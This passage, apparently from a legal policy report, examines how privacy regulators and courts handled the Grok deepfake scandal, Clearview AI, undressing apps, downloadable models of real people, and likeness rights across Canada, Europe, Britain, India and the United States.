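Three of these factors concern what the companies wanted or could have done, and Dufresne criticised their safeguards in detail. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora but did not update the assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026, months after the scandal. The update cited the December incident as evidence that the company's response protocol was effective. xAI had foreseen that someone might use Grok to make photorealistic pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Apart from its filters, its main safeguard was to limit how much people could do without logging in. It rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as low and had not considered that large numbers of users might make them. Nor had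 it assessed the @Grok account separately, because the account involved no new data processing. Dufresne objected that the account affected privacy differently, since everyone in the thread could see the result.

X seems to have overlooked the same risk in Europe. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under that act, the EU's law on online platforms. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

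So section 5(3) worked here mainly as a rule against offering a service with poor safeguards. One can fairly object that the section is about purposes. Both companies insisted that they never intended Grok to make such pictures, and xAI's terms prohibited pornographic depictions of people. Treating the pictures as part of the companies' purpose broadens the word to include uses they could foresee and failed to prevent. That reading seems justified in this case because xAI had written the risk down. It would be harder to justify for a company whose users found a misuse that nobody had anticipated.

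In practice, Dufresne's remedies also applied to what users could get from the service, rather than to the underlying model. He recommended suspending Grok Imagine's image functions until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient, but he did not recommend retraining or deleting the model. The same model with effective filters would apparently comply with the act, while a much weaker model with no filters would not.

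Dufresne's recommendation requires safeguards "sufficient" to prevent sexualised deepfakes, but he set no acceptable failure rate. The findings also leave the complaint unresolved because the companies had not shown that their safeguards were effective in "fully mitigating" the problem. No filter catches everything, so if a single successful evasion counted as a failure, a company could comply only by refusing to edit pictures of people at all, and the rule would come close to a ban on the capability. Dufresne probably did not mean this, since he welcomed improvements that fell short of full mitigation.

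The act also applies only if the picture concerns an identifiable person, so it does not stop a service from producing sexual images of people who don't exist. Dufresne investigated only sexualised deepfakes, which leaves open whether the act covers the false picture of the teacher at a party. She could argue that she never expected the use and that she might lose her job over it. His reasoning would support her, but the party picture is much less obviously harmful than a sexualised deepfake, and a filter would struggle to distinguish it from a harmless joke.

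A filter can often recognise a request to undress someone, but a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer sounds like ordinary speech, so the provider of a voice cloner would have to check whether the speaker has agreed. This is more practical for voices than for photographs, because the service can ask the speaker to read out a newly generated sentence and compare that recording with the voice to be cloned. A provider that skipped this check would find it hard to argue, in Canada or in Europe, that consent was impossible to verify.

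### The suspension that Canada could not order

Dufresne made five recommendations. The companies should:

1. suspend Grok Imagine on all their products immediately, until they could demonstrate that the safeguards were sufficient;
2. introduce, within six months, a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image tools and other new products;
3. provide an annual audit of the safeguards by an independent third party, with statistics on their effectiveness, until they had fully resolved the problem;
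4. document, within six months, that they regularly look for sexualised deepfakes that get past the safeguards, without waiting for an incident;
5. report within three months on improvements that xAI was already exploring, such as clearer warnings and more testing before release.

They refused the first and agreed to the others. They disputed the findings, said they were taking all reasonable steps, and called suspension unwarranted. xAI told the commissioner that it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors. It had also stopped non-paying users from generating pictures in the app's main image section, and it was testing a system that considers the context of a request. Both companies promised quarterly reports with statistics.

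The commissioner could not force a suspension because the current law gives him no power to issue orders, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). He can take a case to the Federal Court, which can order a company to change its practices, but this requires a new hearing. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, Dufresne (2026) asked parliament for binding orders and fines, and for a legal duty to assess privacy risks before high-risk projects. He also said the safeguards should have been in place from the outset.

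As a measure of the companies' success, X Corp. said in March 2026 that its actions had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. Dufresne pointed out that it was unclear what total had fallen by half, so nobody could tell how many deepfakes remained. If the starting point was close to the 3 million that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for eleven days, half would still be 1.5 million in a similar period. A company can also count only the violations it detects, and xAI had changed its detection software, so the figures from before and after the change may not be comparable. xAI provided no figures for its standalone app.

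### The Irish and British investigations

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities from around the world published a joint statement on AI-generated images and videos of real people, taking a similar view of what the law requires. They wrote that organisations that develop or use such systems should build in safeguards against misuse, explain clearly what their systems can do and which uses they prohibit, respond quickly to requests to remove harmful pictures, and protect children more strictly. The statement creates no new duties and nobody can enforce it directly, but a company can hardly claim later that it did not know how regulators read the existing law.

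Ireland's data protection regulator can enforce its interpretation of the law against X across the EU. On 17 February, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X's European operating company. The inquiry concerns the apparent creation and publication of sexualised images of real people, including children, and is separate from the commission's inquiry into training on users' posts. The commission is examining whether X followed the general principles of data protection, had a legal ground for processing the data, built data protection into the design and assessed the risks beforehand. Unlike Dufresne, the commission can order changes, stop the processing or impose a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. By early December it had not announced a decision.

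In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, opened formal investigations of X and xAI on 3 February. The ICO (2026) lists creating synthetic or manipulated images of real people as high-risk processing that needs appropriate safeguards, and says it will examine design choices as well as legal grounds. It can fine companies up to 4% of turnover. The investigation was still under way on 8 October, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). By then, ten other AI developers had changed how they handle personal data, or promised to, under a supervision programme. The ICO had chosen xAI as the eleventh developer to supervise but paused that work because of the formal investigation.

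Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is investigating X under a different law, the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom can impose higher fines than the ICO, up to 10% of revenue, and can ask a court to block a site. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content on 14 October, after X had fixed some age checks for pornography, which were unrelated to the Grok reports. But the act's coverage of chatbots is limited. Ofcom said early in 2026 that it could not investigate xAI over images from the standalone app, according to The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI’s sexual images*. The ICO could investigate xAI over those images, because xAI processes personal data whenever a user uploads a photograph.

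One victim, Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had criticised Grok, sued xAI in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. In July she asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" that would stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, xAI would have to comply, whereas a Canadian finding cannot compel it to. It could filter for Asato alone, but that would run into the face-matching problem that also complicates erasure requests. Blocking sexualised edits of all real people would protect her and everyone else without a face database.

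### Italian orders that stopped a service

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further than other authorities by ordering services to stop first and investigating afterwards. The GDPR allows an authority to limit or ban processing temporarily. If a company has an establishment in the EU, the authority in the country where it is established normally takes the lead. The companies in the Italian cases had no EU establishment at the time, so the Garante could act alone.

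In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a company in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing Italian users' data through ClothOff, a service that produces fake nude and pornographic pictures of real people from ordinary photographs. Anyone could use it, including children. The service did not check whether the person in the photograph had agreed, and the pictures carried no sign that they were artificial. The Garante relied on the principles of fairness and accountability and on the duty of data protection by design, none of which required knowledge of ClothOff's training data.

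ClothOff's service was undressing people, so its case did not raise the difficulty over purposes that Dufresne faced. But the order limits the processing of Italian users' data, so it may not help a woman in Milan whose photograph somebody uploads from Madrid. The EU has since banned such tools under its AI Act.

**ChatGPT.** The Garante's earlier orders against chatbots show what a stop order can achieve, though they had little to do with pictures or voices. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a lack of information for users, no legal ground for training and no age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it four weeks later with clearer notices, a form for objecting to training and a question about age. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

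In February 2023, the Garante stopped Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka, because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It lifted the restriction that summer, subject to conditions. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for processing personal data without a legal ground and failing to inform users properly, and found that the age checks were still deficient.

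**DeepSeek.** In January 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and on what legal basis. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

### What changed in the products

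| Service | What the authority did | What changed in the product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy: stop order in 2023; fine in 2024, later annulled | Notices, an objection form and an age question, after a four-week closure in Italy |
| Replika | Italy: stop order in 2023; fine in 2025 | Age checks that the Garante still found deficient; sexual role play removed in early 2023, then restored for older accounts |
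| DeepSeek | Italy: stop order in 2025 | The app disappeared from Italian app stores |
| ClothOff | Italy: stop order in 2025 | The order required no change to the generator, only an end to processing Italian users' data |
| Grok | Canada: findings and recommendations in 2026 | Stronger filters and limits on non-paying users; no suspension |

OpenAI changed ChatGPT because it wanted to return to the Italian market. The court later annulled the fine, but the changes were real. A company that doesn't care about the market can leave it or ignore the order. Even OpenAI's changes concerned only the information it gave people, their ability to object and age checks, and it did not have to remove any of the model's capabilities.

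The Grok changes more directly affected what users could produce, but it is hard to credit them to Dufresne. xAI introduced its main technical blocks on 8 and 14 January, before he opened his investigation. By then, the ICO had publicly confirmed it was seeking urgent information from the companies, Ofcom had opened its case, and newspapers around the world were reporting the scandal. xAI limited non-paying users of the standalone app and improved its detection of clothing requests later, during his investigation, so his influence on those changes is more plausible.

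AI Forensics offers some outside evidence that the January blocks worked. By 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of the Grok images it sampled showed people in minimal attire, compared with more than half around Christmas. The drop is larger than the one X Corp. reported, but these percentages do not measure how many pictures remained or indicate whether anybody had consented to them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated pictures still on Grok's platform. Some of them may have predated the new filters, since blocking new pictures does not remove old ones.

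Outsiders can sample what @Grok posts in public threads, but they cannot see what people make privately in the standalone app. xAI could not say how many such pictures users had generated there. To oversee the app, the Canadian authority has to rely on the quarterly reports and independent audits that the companies have promised.

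## Users, downloadable models and companies abroad

xAI can change Grok for all its users at once, so an authority that can compel xAI can change what all of them get. That does not work when a man downloads an image generator, runs it on his own computer and gives it the music teacher's portrait. An authority would have to act against him, against whoever trained or hosts the model, or against the site where he posts the picture. If any of them is outside Europe, it also needs a way to enforce its decision there.

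### Where private use ends

The GDPR does not apply to individuals who process data in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who sent holiday pictures to a cousin would need a legal ground. Under Recital 18, the activity can include letters, address books and social networking, but must have no connection with professional or commercial life.

The EU's Court of Justice reads the household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had published web pages about her parish colleagues. The Court held that the exemption does not cover publishing personal data online to an indefinite number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had fixed a camera to his house after someone broke his windows. Although he kept the recordings at home, the Court held that this was not a purely household activity because the camera also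 filmed the street and the house opposite.

If the man posts the teacher's picture on an open account, the GDPR therefore applies to him. He needs a legal ground, and he has none for a picture of her undressed. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies if he shares it in a group chat. Recital 18 treats correspondence as personal, but neither judgment settles how large a group can be before a message to it becomes a publication.

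A user who generates a picture from a stranger's portrait on a school website is probably exempt from the GDPR if he keeps the result on his own disk. *Ryneš* gives only weak support for arguing that he went outside his private life by taking the portrait, because that case concerned a camera that recorded passers-by continuously. The same argument would also apply to anyone who saves a newspaper photograph to a phone. If he uses an online service, the GDPR still binds the company. If he runs the model himself and shows nobody the result, the GDPR binds no one, and only other laws can apply to him.

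### Users who publish

Spain's data protection agency has fined an individual over a deepfake. In 2023, girls in the town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to turn their social media photographs into nude pictures, which then circulated among other children. A juvenile court put 15 children on probation for a year. In 2025 the agency fined one person €2,000 for sharing such material, and cut the fine to €1,200 because the person admitted responsibility and paid early. The agency did not need to know anything about the app's training data or its operator, but it did need to know who had shared the pictures, which is easier to find out in a small town than when the account is anonymous.

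*Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2026) is a general warning to users from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The authority adopted it on 18 December 2025 and wrote that people and companies that give AI generators the real voices or images of others are likely to break the GDPR if they have no legal ground or don't clearly inform those people beforehand. The warning carries no penalty, but anyone who ignores it will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know the rules.

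The duty to inform people beforehand means that someone who wants to clone the teacher's voice would have to tell her first, which would give her a chance to object. The Garante left two gaps. It repeated the GDPR's test for biometric data without deciding whether voice cloning meets it, and it acknowledged that the GDPR does not cover purely personal use.

In July 2026, the Garante ruled on a professional user of AI, the satirical Mediaset programme *Striscia la Notizia*. The programme had taken real footage of Enrico Mentana, who runs the news on the rival channel La7, and used AI to make him appear to speak lines by its own writers. Mentana complained that many viewers had believed the clips. Commenters had called him a drunk and a clown.

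The broadcaster, R.T.I., had paid La7 for the footage and said it had changed only the voice (PPC Land, 2026). It argued that satire does not have to be true, and that it had labelled the clips before the AI Act's labelling duty for deepfakes began on 2 August. The Garante accepted that satire does not need the subject's consent, but found that R.T.I. had breached the duties of fairness and transparency and of data protection by design. The clips showed Mentana in his own studio commenting on real news, without enough exaggeration to make the satire obvious. The labels were not clear enough for an average or inattentive viewer, or for someone who tuned in halfway through.

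The Garante banned further use of Mentana's data in this way and issued a formal warning, but imposed no fine because the legal question was new. Breaching the ban can be a criminal offence. The licence from La7 did not help R.T.I., because Mentana was not a party to it. The decision did not depend on how the voice software had been trained.

The standard is strict for satirists, since good impressions often fool someone. Mentana answered that a human impressionist reproduces a person's traits without using recordings of that person, whereas R.T.I. had altered Mentana's actual image. On that view, the legality of a parody depends partly on how its makers produced it. That follows naturally from a law about data, though it is an odd way to regulate satire.

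### Models that anyone can download

R.T.I. could comply by taking down its clips, but someone who has published a model's weights cannot change the copies others have saved. The person depicted may never learn that those copies exist.

The best count of person-specific models is still that of Hawkins and colleagues, which runs to December 2024. They found 34,439 models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", and 80% of these were also tagged for low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that needs little computing power. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024. In that month, 44.3% of the new low-rank add-ons for Flux, a popular image generator, depicted real people. The researchers also checked popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants by hand and classed 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai as deepfake models, compared with 197 of 5,158 on Hugging Face.

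The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. One account had posted 975 models, so the researchers suggest that banning users could slow the supply. The effect would be limited, because those 975 are less than 3% of the total and about half the accounts had posted only one model.

These figures measure the supply of models better than the harm they cause. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they cannot say how realistic or sexual the models' output is. Download counts do not show what people did with the files. The larger count also relies on uploaders' own tags. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and only 77 were tagged "nude", but the researchers suspect that uploaders avoid explicit words to stay within the sites' rules.

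Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, but none of the model pages the researchers examined mentioned consent. Civitai prohibited showing real people in suggestive contexts but did not clearly prohibit models of them, so an uploader could comply by choosing sample images that were not suggestive. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

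If somebody fine-tunes a model on the teacher's thirty photographs and uploads it, the file is personal data about her by the EDPB's reasoning. The uploader chose her, gathered the pictures and published the result, and is therefore a controller who cannot claim the household exemption. People who download the file are responsible for what they do with it, unless their use is purely private.

The developer of the underlying image generator has a much weaker link to her. It did not choose her and has no control over the uploader's copy. If the developer relied on legitimate interest for the training, an authority could still question the decision to release the weights, because foreseeable misuse counts in the balancing test.

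Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, a controller that has made someone's data public and must erase them has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants the copies erased too. An uploader can delete the file and post a notice, but usually does not know who downloaded it, and people who keep it for private use have no duty to respond. The hosting site is therefore the most useful target for an order, if the law treats it as responsible.

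### What *Russmedia* asks of websites

In August 2018, an unidentified person posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-ads site run by Russmedia. The advertisement included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but by then it had appeared on other websites. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000, a second court ruled that Russmedia was only a host and not liable, and a third referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

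The Court of Justice held in December 2025 that the site was a controller, because the advertisement reached the public only through it. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the site must, before publication, identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the site must refuse the advertisement unless the person shown has given explicit consent or another exception in the GDPR applies. It must also try to prevent others from copying such advertisements. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the EU rules that normally shield hosts from liability for what users post.

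Before the ruling, a site could usually wait for a complaint, but for the woman in Cluj even removal within an hour came too late. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the ruling may shift the focus from reacting to notices to taking measures before publication.

Woods (2025) notes disagreement over how far the ruling extends beyond classified ads. The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms, which let the company copy, alter and pass on advertisements for its own purposes. Many social networks have similar terms but handle far more posts. Checking identities would also make it harder to post anonymously, including for someone who wants to write about her own illness. This loss of anonymity seems easier to justify for nude pictures than for text.

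If the ruling extends to image-sharing sites, they would have to check pictures before publishing them and block one that appears to show the teacher having sex, because false data about someone's sex life is still sensitive. The false picture of her drunk at a party would probably pass these checks. A model fine-tuned on her ordinary portraits might also pass, since the file shows nothing sensitive until someone runs it. The strictest duties could therefore apply to an explicit sample image on a model's page but not to the model itself. The site would still need a legal ground for offering the file, and it is hard to think of a good one if the uploader never asked her.

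### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches, has no establishment in Europe and does not want one. It copies photographs from the public web, computes an embedding of each face and lets customers, mainly police forces, upload a picture to find others of the same person. It claims to have collected more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb.

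European authorities have consistently held that the GDPR protects these photographs even though anyone could see them online. According to the EDPB's summary, the Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal ground, unlawfully processed biometric data and did not properly inform people. Clearview had also ignored two access requests and had not appointed an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of such companies.

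| Country | Year | Fine | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Ban and deletion order |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Ban and deletion order |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | Ban on collection without a legal ground; deletion order |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million | Deletion order; the appeal is pending |
| Austria | 2023 | None | Finding that the processing was unlawful |
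| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders, with further penalties for non-compliance |

Because Clearview has no EU establishment, each country can act, but only for people on its own territory, according to heise online's *Clearview*. The French order could protect the teacher in Lyon but not a colleague in Milan.

Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025, according to an investigation by Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom, and Italy's IrpiMedia. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, the company sent the French authority no proof that it had complied within the two-month deadline. It also did not object to the Dutch fine, and so lost the right to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024).

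Clearview appealed in Britain, arguing that the regulator had no power over it. In 2023 a tribunal agreed, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). British and EU law both cover foreign companies whose processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people on their territory. The judges held that monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later profile a person, even if no human is watching. They also held that a company is covered if its customers do the monitoring, and that working for foreign governments does not put a private company outside the law.

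The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide on the fine, but in December 2025 they gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Clearview argues that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026). Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator, replies that only governments can claim the protection governments enjoy, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026).

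Even if the regulator wins, the ruling may not help much against foreign developers of image and voice generators, because Clearview's database is meant to reveal things about particular people, whereas a training set of portraits is not meant to profile anyone. These developers are more likely to fall under another rule, which covers companies that offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU. That rule covers a foreign company that markets a voice cloner in France, but it may not cover one that posts its model weights for the whole world without aiming at Europeans.

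The clearest changes to Clearview's business came from American courts. In a 2022 settlement under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies across the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gives the people affected a 23% stake in the company.

European authorities have had more success acting against Clearview's customers on their own territory. Sweden's authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview without authorisation, and the Dutch authority has warned that Dutch organisations may not use it. These measures can close a market to the company, and Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, but they do not remove anyone's face from its database.

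Criminal law may apply to the people who run Clearview. In October 2025 noyb filed a complaint with Austrian prosecutors against the company and its managers, who could face prison if convicted. Their risk would be greatest if they travelled to Europe.

ClothOff, the undressing service that the Garante ordered to stop processing Italians' data, is harder to pursue. The order is addressed to a company in the British Virgin Islands, and journalists have linked the service to people in Belarus. It has no police customers for an authority to fine, and its users can keep their pictures private. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores soon after the Garante began questioning the companies behind it, but ClothOff also has a website, which people can use without an app store.

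## Legal rights over one's face and voice

To act against Clearview or ClothOff, an authority had to show that the company was processing personal data unlawfully. A likeness right instead lets a person object to a recognisable imitation of her face or voice, whatever data or method produced it.

One of the best-known cases began in the 1980s, when Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. She refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. In 1988 a US appeals court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California. The commercial didn't use a recording of Midler, so data protection law would have been of little help to her.

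The same reasoning covers zero-shot imitation. Suppose a language school clones the music teacher's voice from a few seconds of her interview, using a speech generator trained only on recordings of paid volunteers, and puts the cloned voice in an advertisement. Under a likeness right, she has to show that the voice is recognisably hers and that she did not agree. She does not have to show that she was in the training data or that the weights contain anything of hers. In India, she could bring this claim even though she published the clip herself and the DPDP Act therefore does not cover it.

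### Who holds the right and what it covers

Some laws protect everyone, while others in practice protect only people whose name or face has commercial value. The older American rules grew out of advertising, so they cover commercial use. Newer ones tend to cover any publication, because a sexual deepfake is at least as harmful as an unauthorised endorsement, even if nobody sells it.

The imitation also has to be recognisable, but it is not obvious who must recognise it. Millions of people can identify a film star's voice, but perhaps only a few hundred pupils and parents can identify the teacher's. Some people also sound alike. In 2024, Scarlett Johansson complained that "Sky", a voice OpenAI had given ChatGPT, sounded strikingly like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actress, speaking naturally. If that is right, a rule based only on resemblance would have let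 Johansson stop the other actress from selling her own voice. This problem did not arise in Midler's case because the agency had set out to copy her.

Nearly all these laws allow for news, criticism and satire. They differ most in how long protection lasts after death and in whether they cover the makers of tools. The table compares India's court-made rules, Germany's mix of statute and case law, a Danish draft, a Tennessee statute and a US federal bill.

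| Law | Who holds the right | What infringes it | After death | Makers of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, High Court orders | In practice, well-known people | Unauthorised use of a name, face, voice or other identifying trait, mostly for gain | Judges in Delhi and Madras have held that it ends | Some interim orders name them |
| Germany | Everyone | Publishing a picture without consent; exploiting a recognisable voice | Heirs can claim its commercial value for ten years | No settled rule |
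| Denmark, 2025 draft | Everyone | Publishing a realistic digital imitation | 50 years | Not covered |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone | Knowingly publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness, real or simulated | Ten years, longer if the heirs keep using it | Covered if unauthorised imitation is the tool's main purpose or function |
| United States, NO FAKES bill of 2025 | Everyone | Publishing a highly realistic digital replica without permission | Up to 70 years | Covered if designed primarily for unauthorised replicas |

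These laws give the teacher little protection against a man who makes a picture of her at home and shows it to nobody. The GDPR has the same gap because it exempts purely personal or household activities.

### India's orders for performers

India has no statute on likeness rights, so lawyers rely on several other areas of law. The Delhi High Court's *Khushi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2026), an interim order of 12 August for a young film actress, records the ones her lawyers used. They relied on personality and publicity rights, which grew out of the right to privacy, under Articles 19 and 21 of the constitution. They added the Copyright Act, which lets performers object to harmful distortions of their performances, and trade mark law, which can protect a name. They also used the common-law rule against passing off, which stops traders from falsely suggesting a connection with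 someone else.

The Delhi court had been developing the right since a 2010 case about dolls that sang like the pop star Daler Mehndi. In September 2023 it applied the right to AI in a suit by the actor Anil Kapoor. Its order barred named defendants and unknown persons from using his name, image, voice and manner of speaking for gain, including through AI. Judges have cited the ruling in most of the later cases.

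In July 2024 the Bombay High Court went further in a case brought by the singer Arijit Singh. Some of the defendants offered tools that converted any recording into his voice. The judge held, at an interim stage, that offering such a tool without the singer's permission itself violates his personality rights. On that view, the provider is liable even before any user publishes a song.

Most of the rulings are interim orders, which a judge makes within days of the filing, often before the people who made the content have appeared in court. The claimant has to show an apparently sound case, that refusing the order would hurt her more than granting it would hurt the defendants, and that money could not repair the harm later. Because the uploaders are often anonymous, she also sues unnamed defendants as "John Doe" or "Ashok Kumar", the Indian equivalent. The order lists the web addresses of the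 material, gives platforms a deadline to remove it and usually makes them disclose who posted it. If copies reappear, the claimant can sometimes ask the platform directly to remove them. An order for the actor Ajay Devgn gives platforms 48 hours to act on such a request or explain their doubts.

The Khushi Kapoor order shows how this works against an AI company. Her lawyers complained that users of an image generator run by SeaArt, a Hong Kong firm, could type her name and get pictures of her. Another defendant, JanitorAI, hosted chatbots that posed as her. The judge barred both companies from exploiting her name, image and likeness through generative AI, chatbots or voice cloning. But the order does not specify what SeaArt must change. Users could still generate new pictures if SeaArt deleted its page of existing ones, and they could still upload her portrait if it blocked her name as a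 prompt. The order's specific deadlines apply to listed web addresses.

Courts are still working out how to enforce these rights in practice. In July 2026 a Bombay judge asked the parties in a deepfake case to devise a workable takedown procedure, according to Bar and Bench's *Preity Zinta moves Bombay High Court against deepfakes, AI generated content* (2026). Courts have continued to issue orders, and Srivastava (2026), in *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of Kriti Sanon*, reports a recent one that covers voice as well as name and image.

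### The Bachchans' case against Google

Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and her husband Abhishek Bachchan, both film stars, went further than earlier claimants by challenging the use of videos to train AI. They filed separate but nearly identical suits in Delhi on 6 September 2025. They sought $450,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Gulf News' *Why did Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek sue YouTube and Google*.

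The defendants in the Delhi High Court case *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan v. Aishwaryaworld.com & Ors* (2025) included a site that posed as Rai Bachchan's official page, sellers of T-shirts and mugs, a chatbot that made sexual remarks in her name, and two YouTube channels with AI-generated videos of her. Google was also a defendant, as the owner of YouTube.

The couple asked the court to order the removal of such videos and to prohibit new ones. They also wanted Google to have safeguards so that videos uploaded anyway would not be used to train other companies' AI, as Reuters' *Spooked by AI, Bollywood stars drag Google into fight for 'personality rights'* (2025) reported. They targeted a YouTube setting that lets creators opt in to sharing their videos with outside developers, such as OpenAI, Meta and xAI, according to Storyboard18. In filings quoted by GDN Online, they argued that training on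 these videos "has the potential to multiply the instances of use of any infringing content".

The complaint identifies a real flaw in the consent, which comes from whoever uploaded the video and not from the woman it depicts. The feared effect on models is less certain. An image generator that can draw Aishwarya Rai Bachchan probably learned to do so from thousands of real photographs, so leaving out the deepfakes would hardly affect that ability. Leaving them out might do more to stop a model from associating her name with sexual scenes, a risk that Ajay Devgn's lawyers later raised in his suit.

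In *Abhishek Bachchan v. The Bollywood Tee Shop & Ors* (2025), the Delhi High Court on 10 September gave Google 72 hours to remove the listed videos and seven days to disclose the details of those who had posted them. The ban on exploiting Bachchan's persona covers the sellers, the channels and unknown persons, but not Google. The order contains no direction about training, and the judge left that request for later. In his wife's case, Google had to take down the channels within seven days of receiving notice, according to SCC Online (2025). The court asked Google for a written response and listed both suits for 15 January 2026. No ruling on the training request appears to have followed.

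Devgn made the same argument in November 2025. According to the Delhi High Court's *Ajay alias Vishal Veeru Devgan v. The Artists Planet & Ors* (2025), his lawyer said that Google was in the case only because of its third-party training policy. A different judge ordered takedowns and did not discuss the policy. However, her general ban on exploiting his name, image and voice through any technology, including machine learning, covers Google. Devgn could argue that passing on videos of him for training breaches the ban, but it is weak support for that reading because it is so broad and the judge did not discuss training.

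Another suit by the family shows how slowly the law is settling. Abhishek's father, Amitabh Bachchan, sued in 2022 and won a permanent injunction in November 2026, according to *Delhi High Court passes permanent injunction in Amitabh Bachchan's personality rights suit* (Jha). *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes the injunction as a bar on unauthorised commercial use of his name, image and voice, so even this final ruling is about use.

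The other suit concerns the couple's daughter Aaradhya. In 2023 a judge stopped several YouTube channels from publishing false stories about her health. In August 2026 the judge now hearing the case questioned the theory behind such claims. In the Delhi High Court's *Ms. Aaradhya Bachchan and Anr. v. Bollywood Time & Ors* (2026), he asked whether a family name is itself intellectual property, whether fake news about a person violates any intellectual property right, and whether courts can treat injury to reputation as such a violation. According to PTI's *Does reputation flow generationally?* (2026), he also asked how many generations a surname's reputation would last.

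His questions matter in practice because claimants have found it easier to get an early order when they can present a defamation complaint as a violation of their personality rights. In defamation cases, Indian courts are reluctant to silence a publisher before trial, and the Supreme Court repeated in 2024 that they should do so only in exceptional cases.

### Denmark's draft and a cloned voice in Berlin

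In June 2025 the Danish government announced that it would use copyright law to give everyone a right over digital imitations of their body, face and voice. Under the draft published that July, nobody could make available to the public a realistic digital imitation of a person without consent. Protection would last for 50 years after death, and performers would get a parallel right over imitations of their performances. A person could claim damages under ordinary Danish law and demand that a platform remove the imitation. The planned start date was 31 March 2026, but parliament had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

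The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. Copyright law is an odd place for these rules, since people don't create their own faces, but using it is practical because platforms already have procedures for removing material that infringes copyright.

Denmark held the presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2025 and said it would promote the idea to other member states. The EU has no general likeness right of its own, but most member states protect people's images under national laws that predate generative AI.

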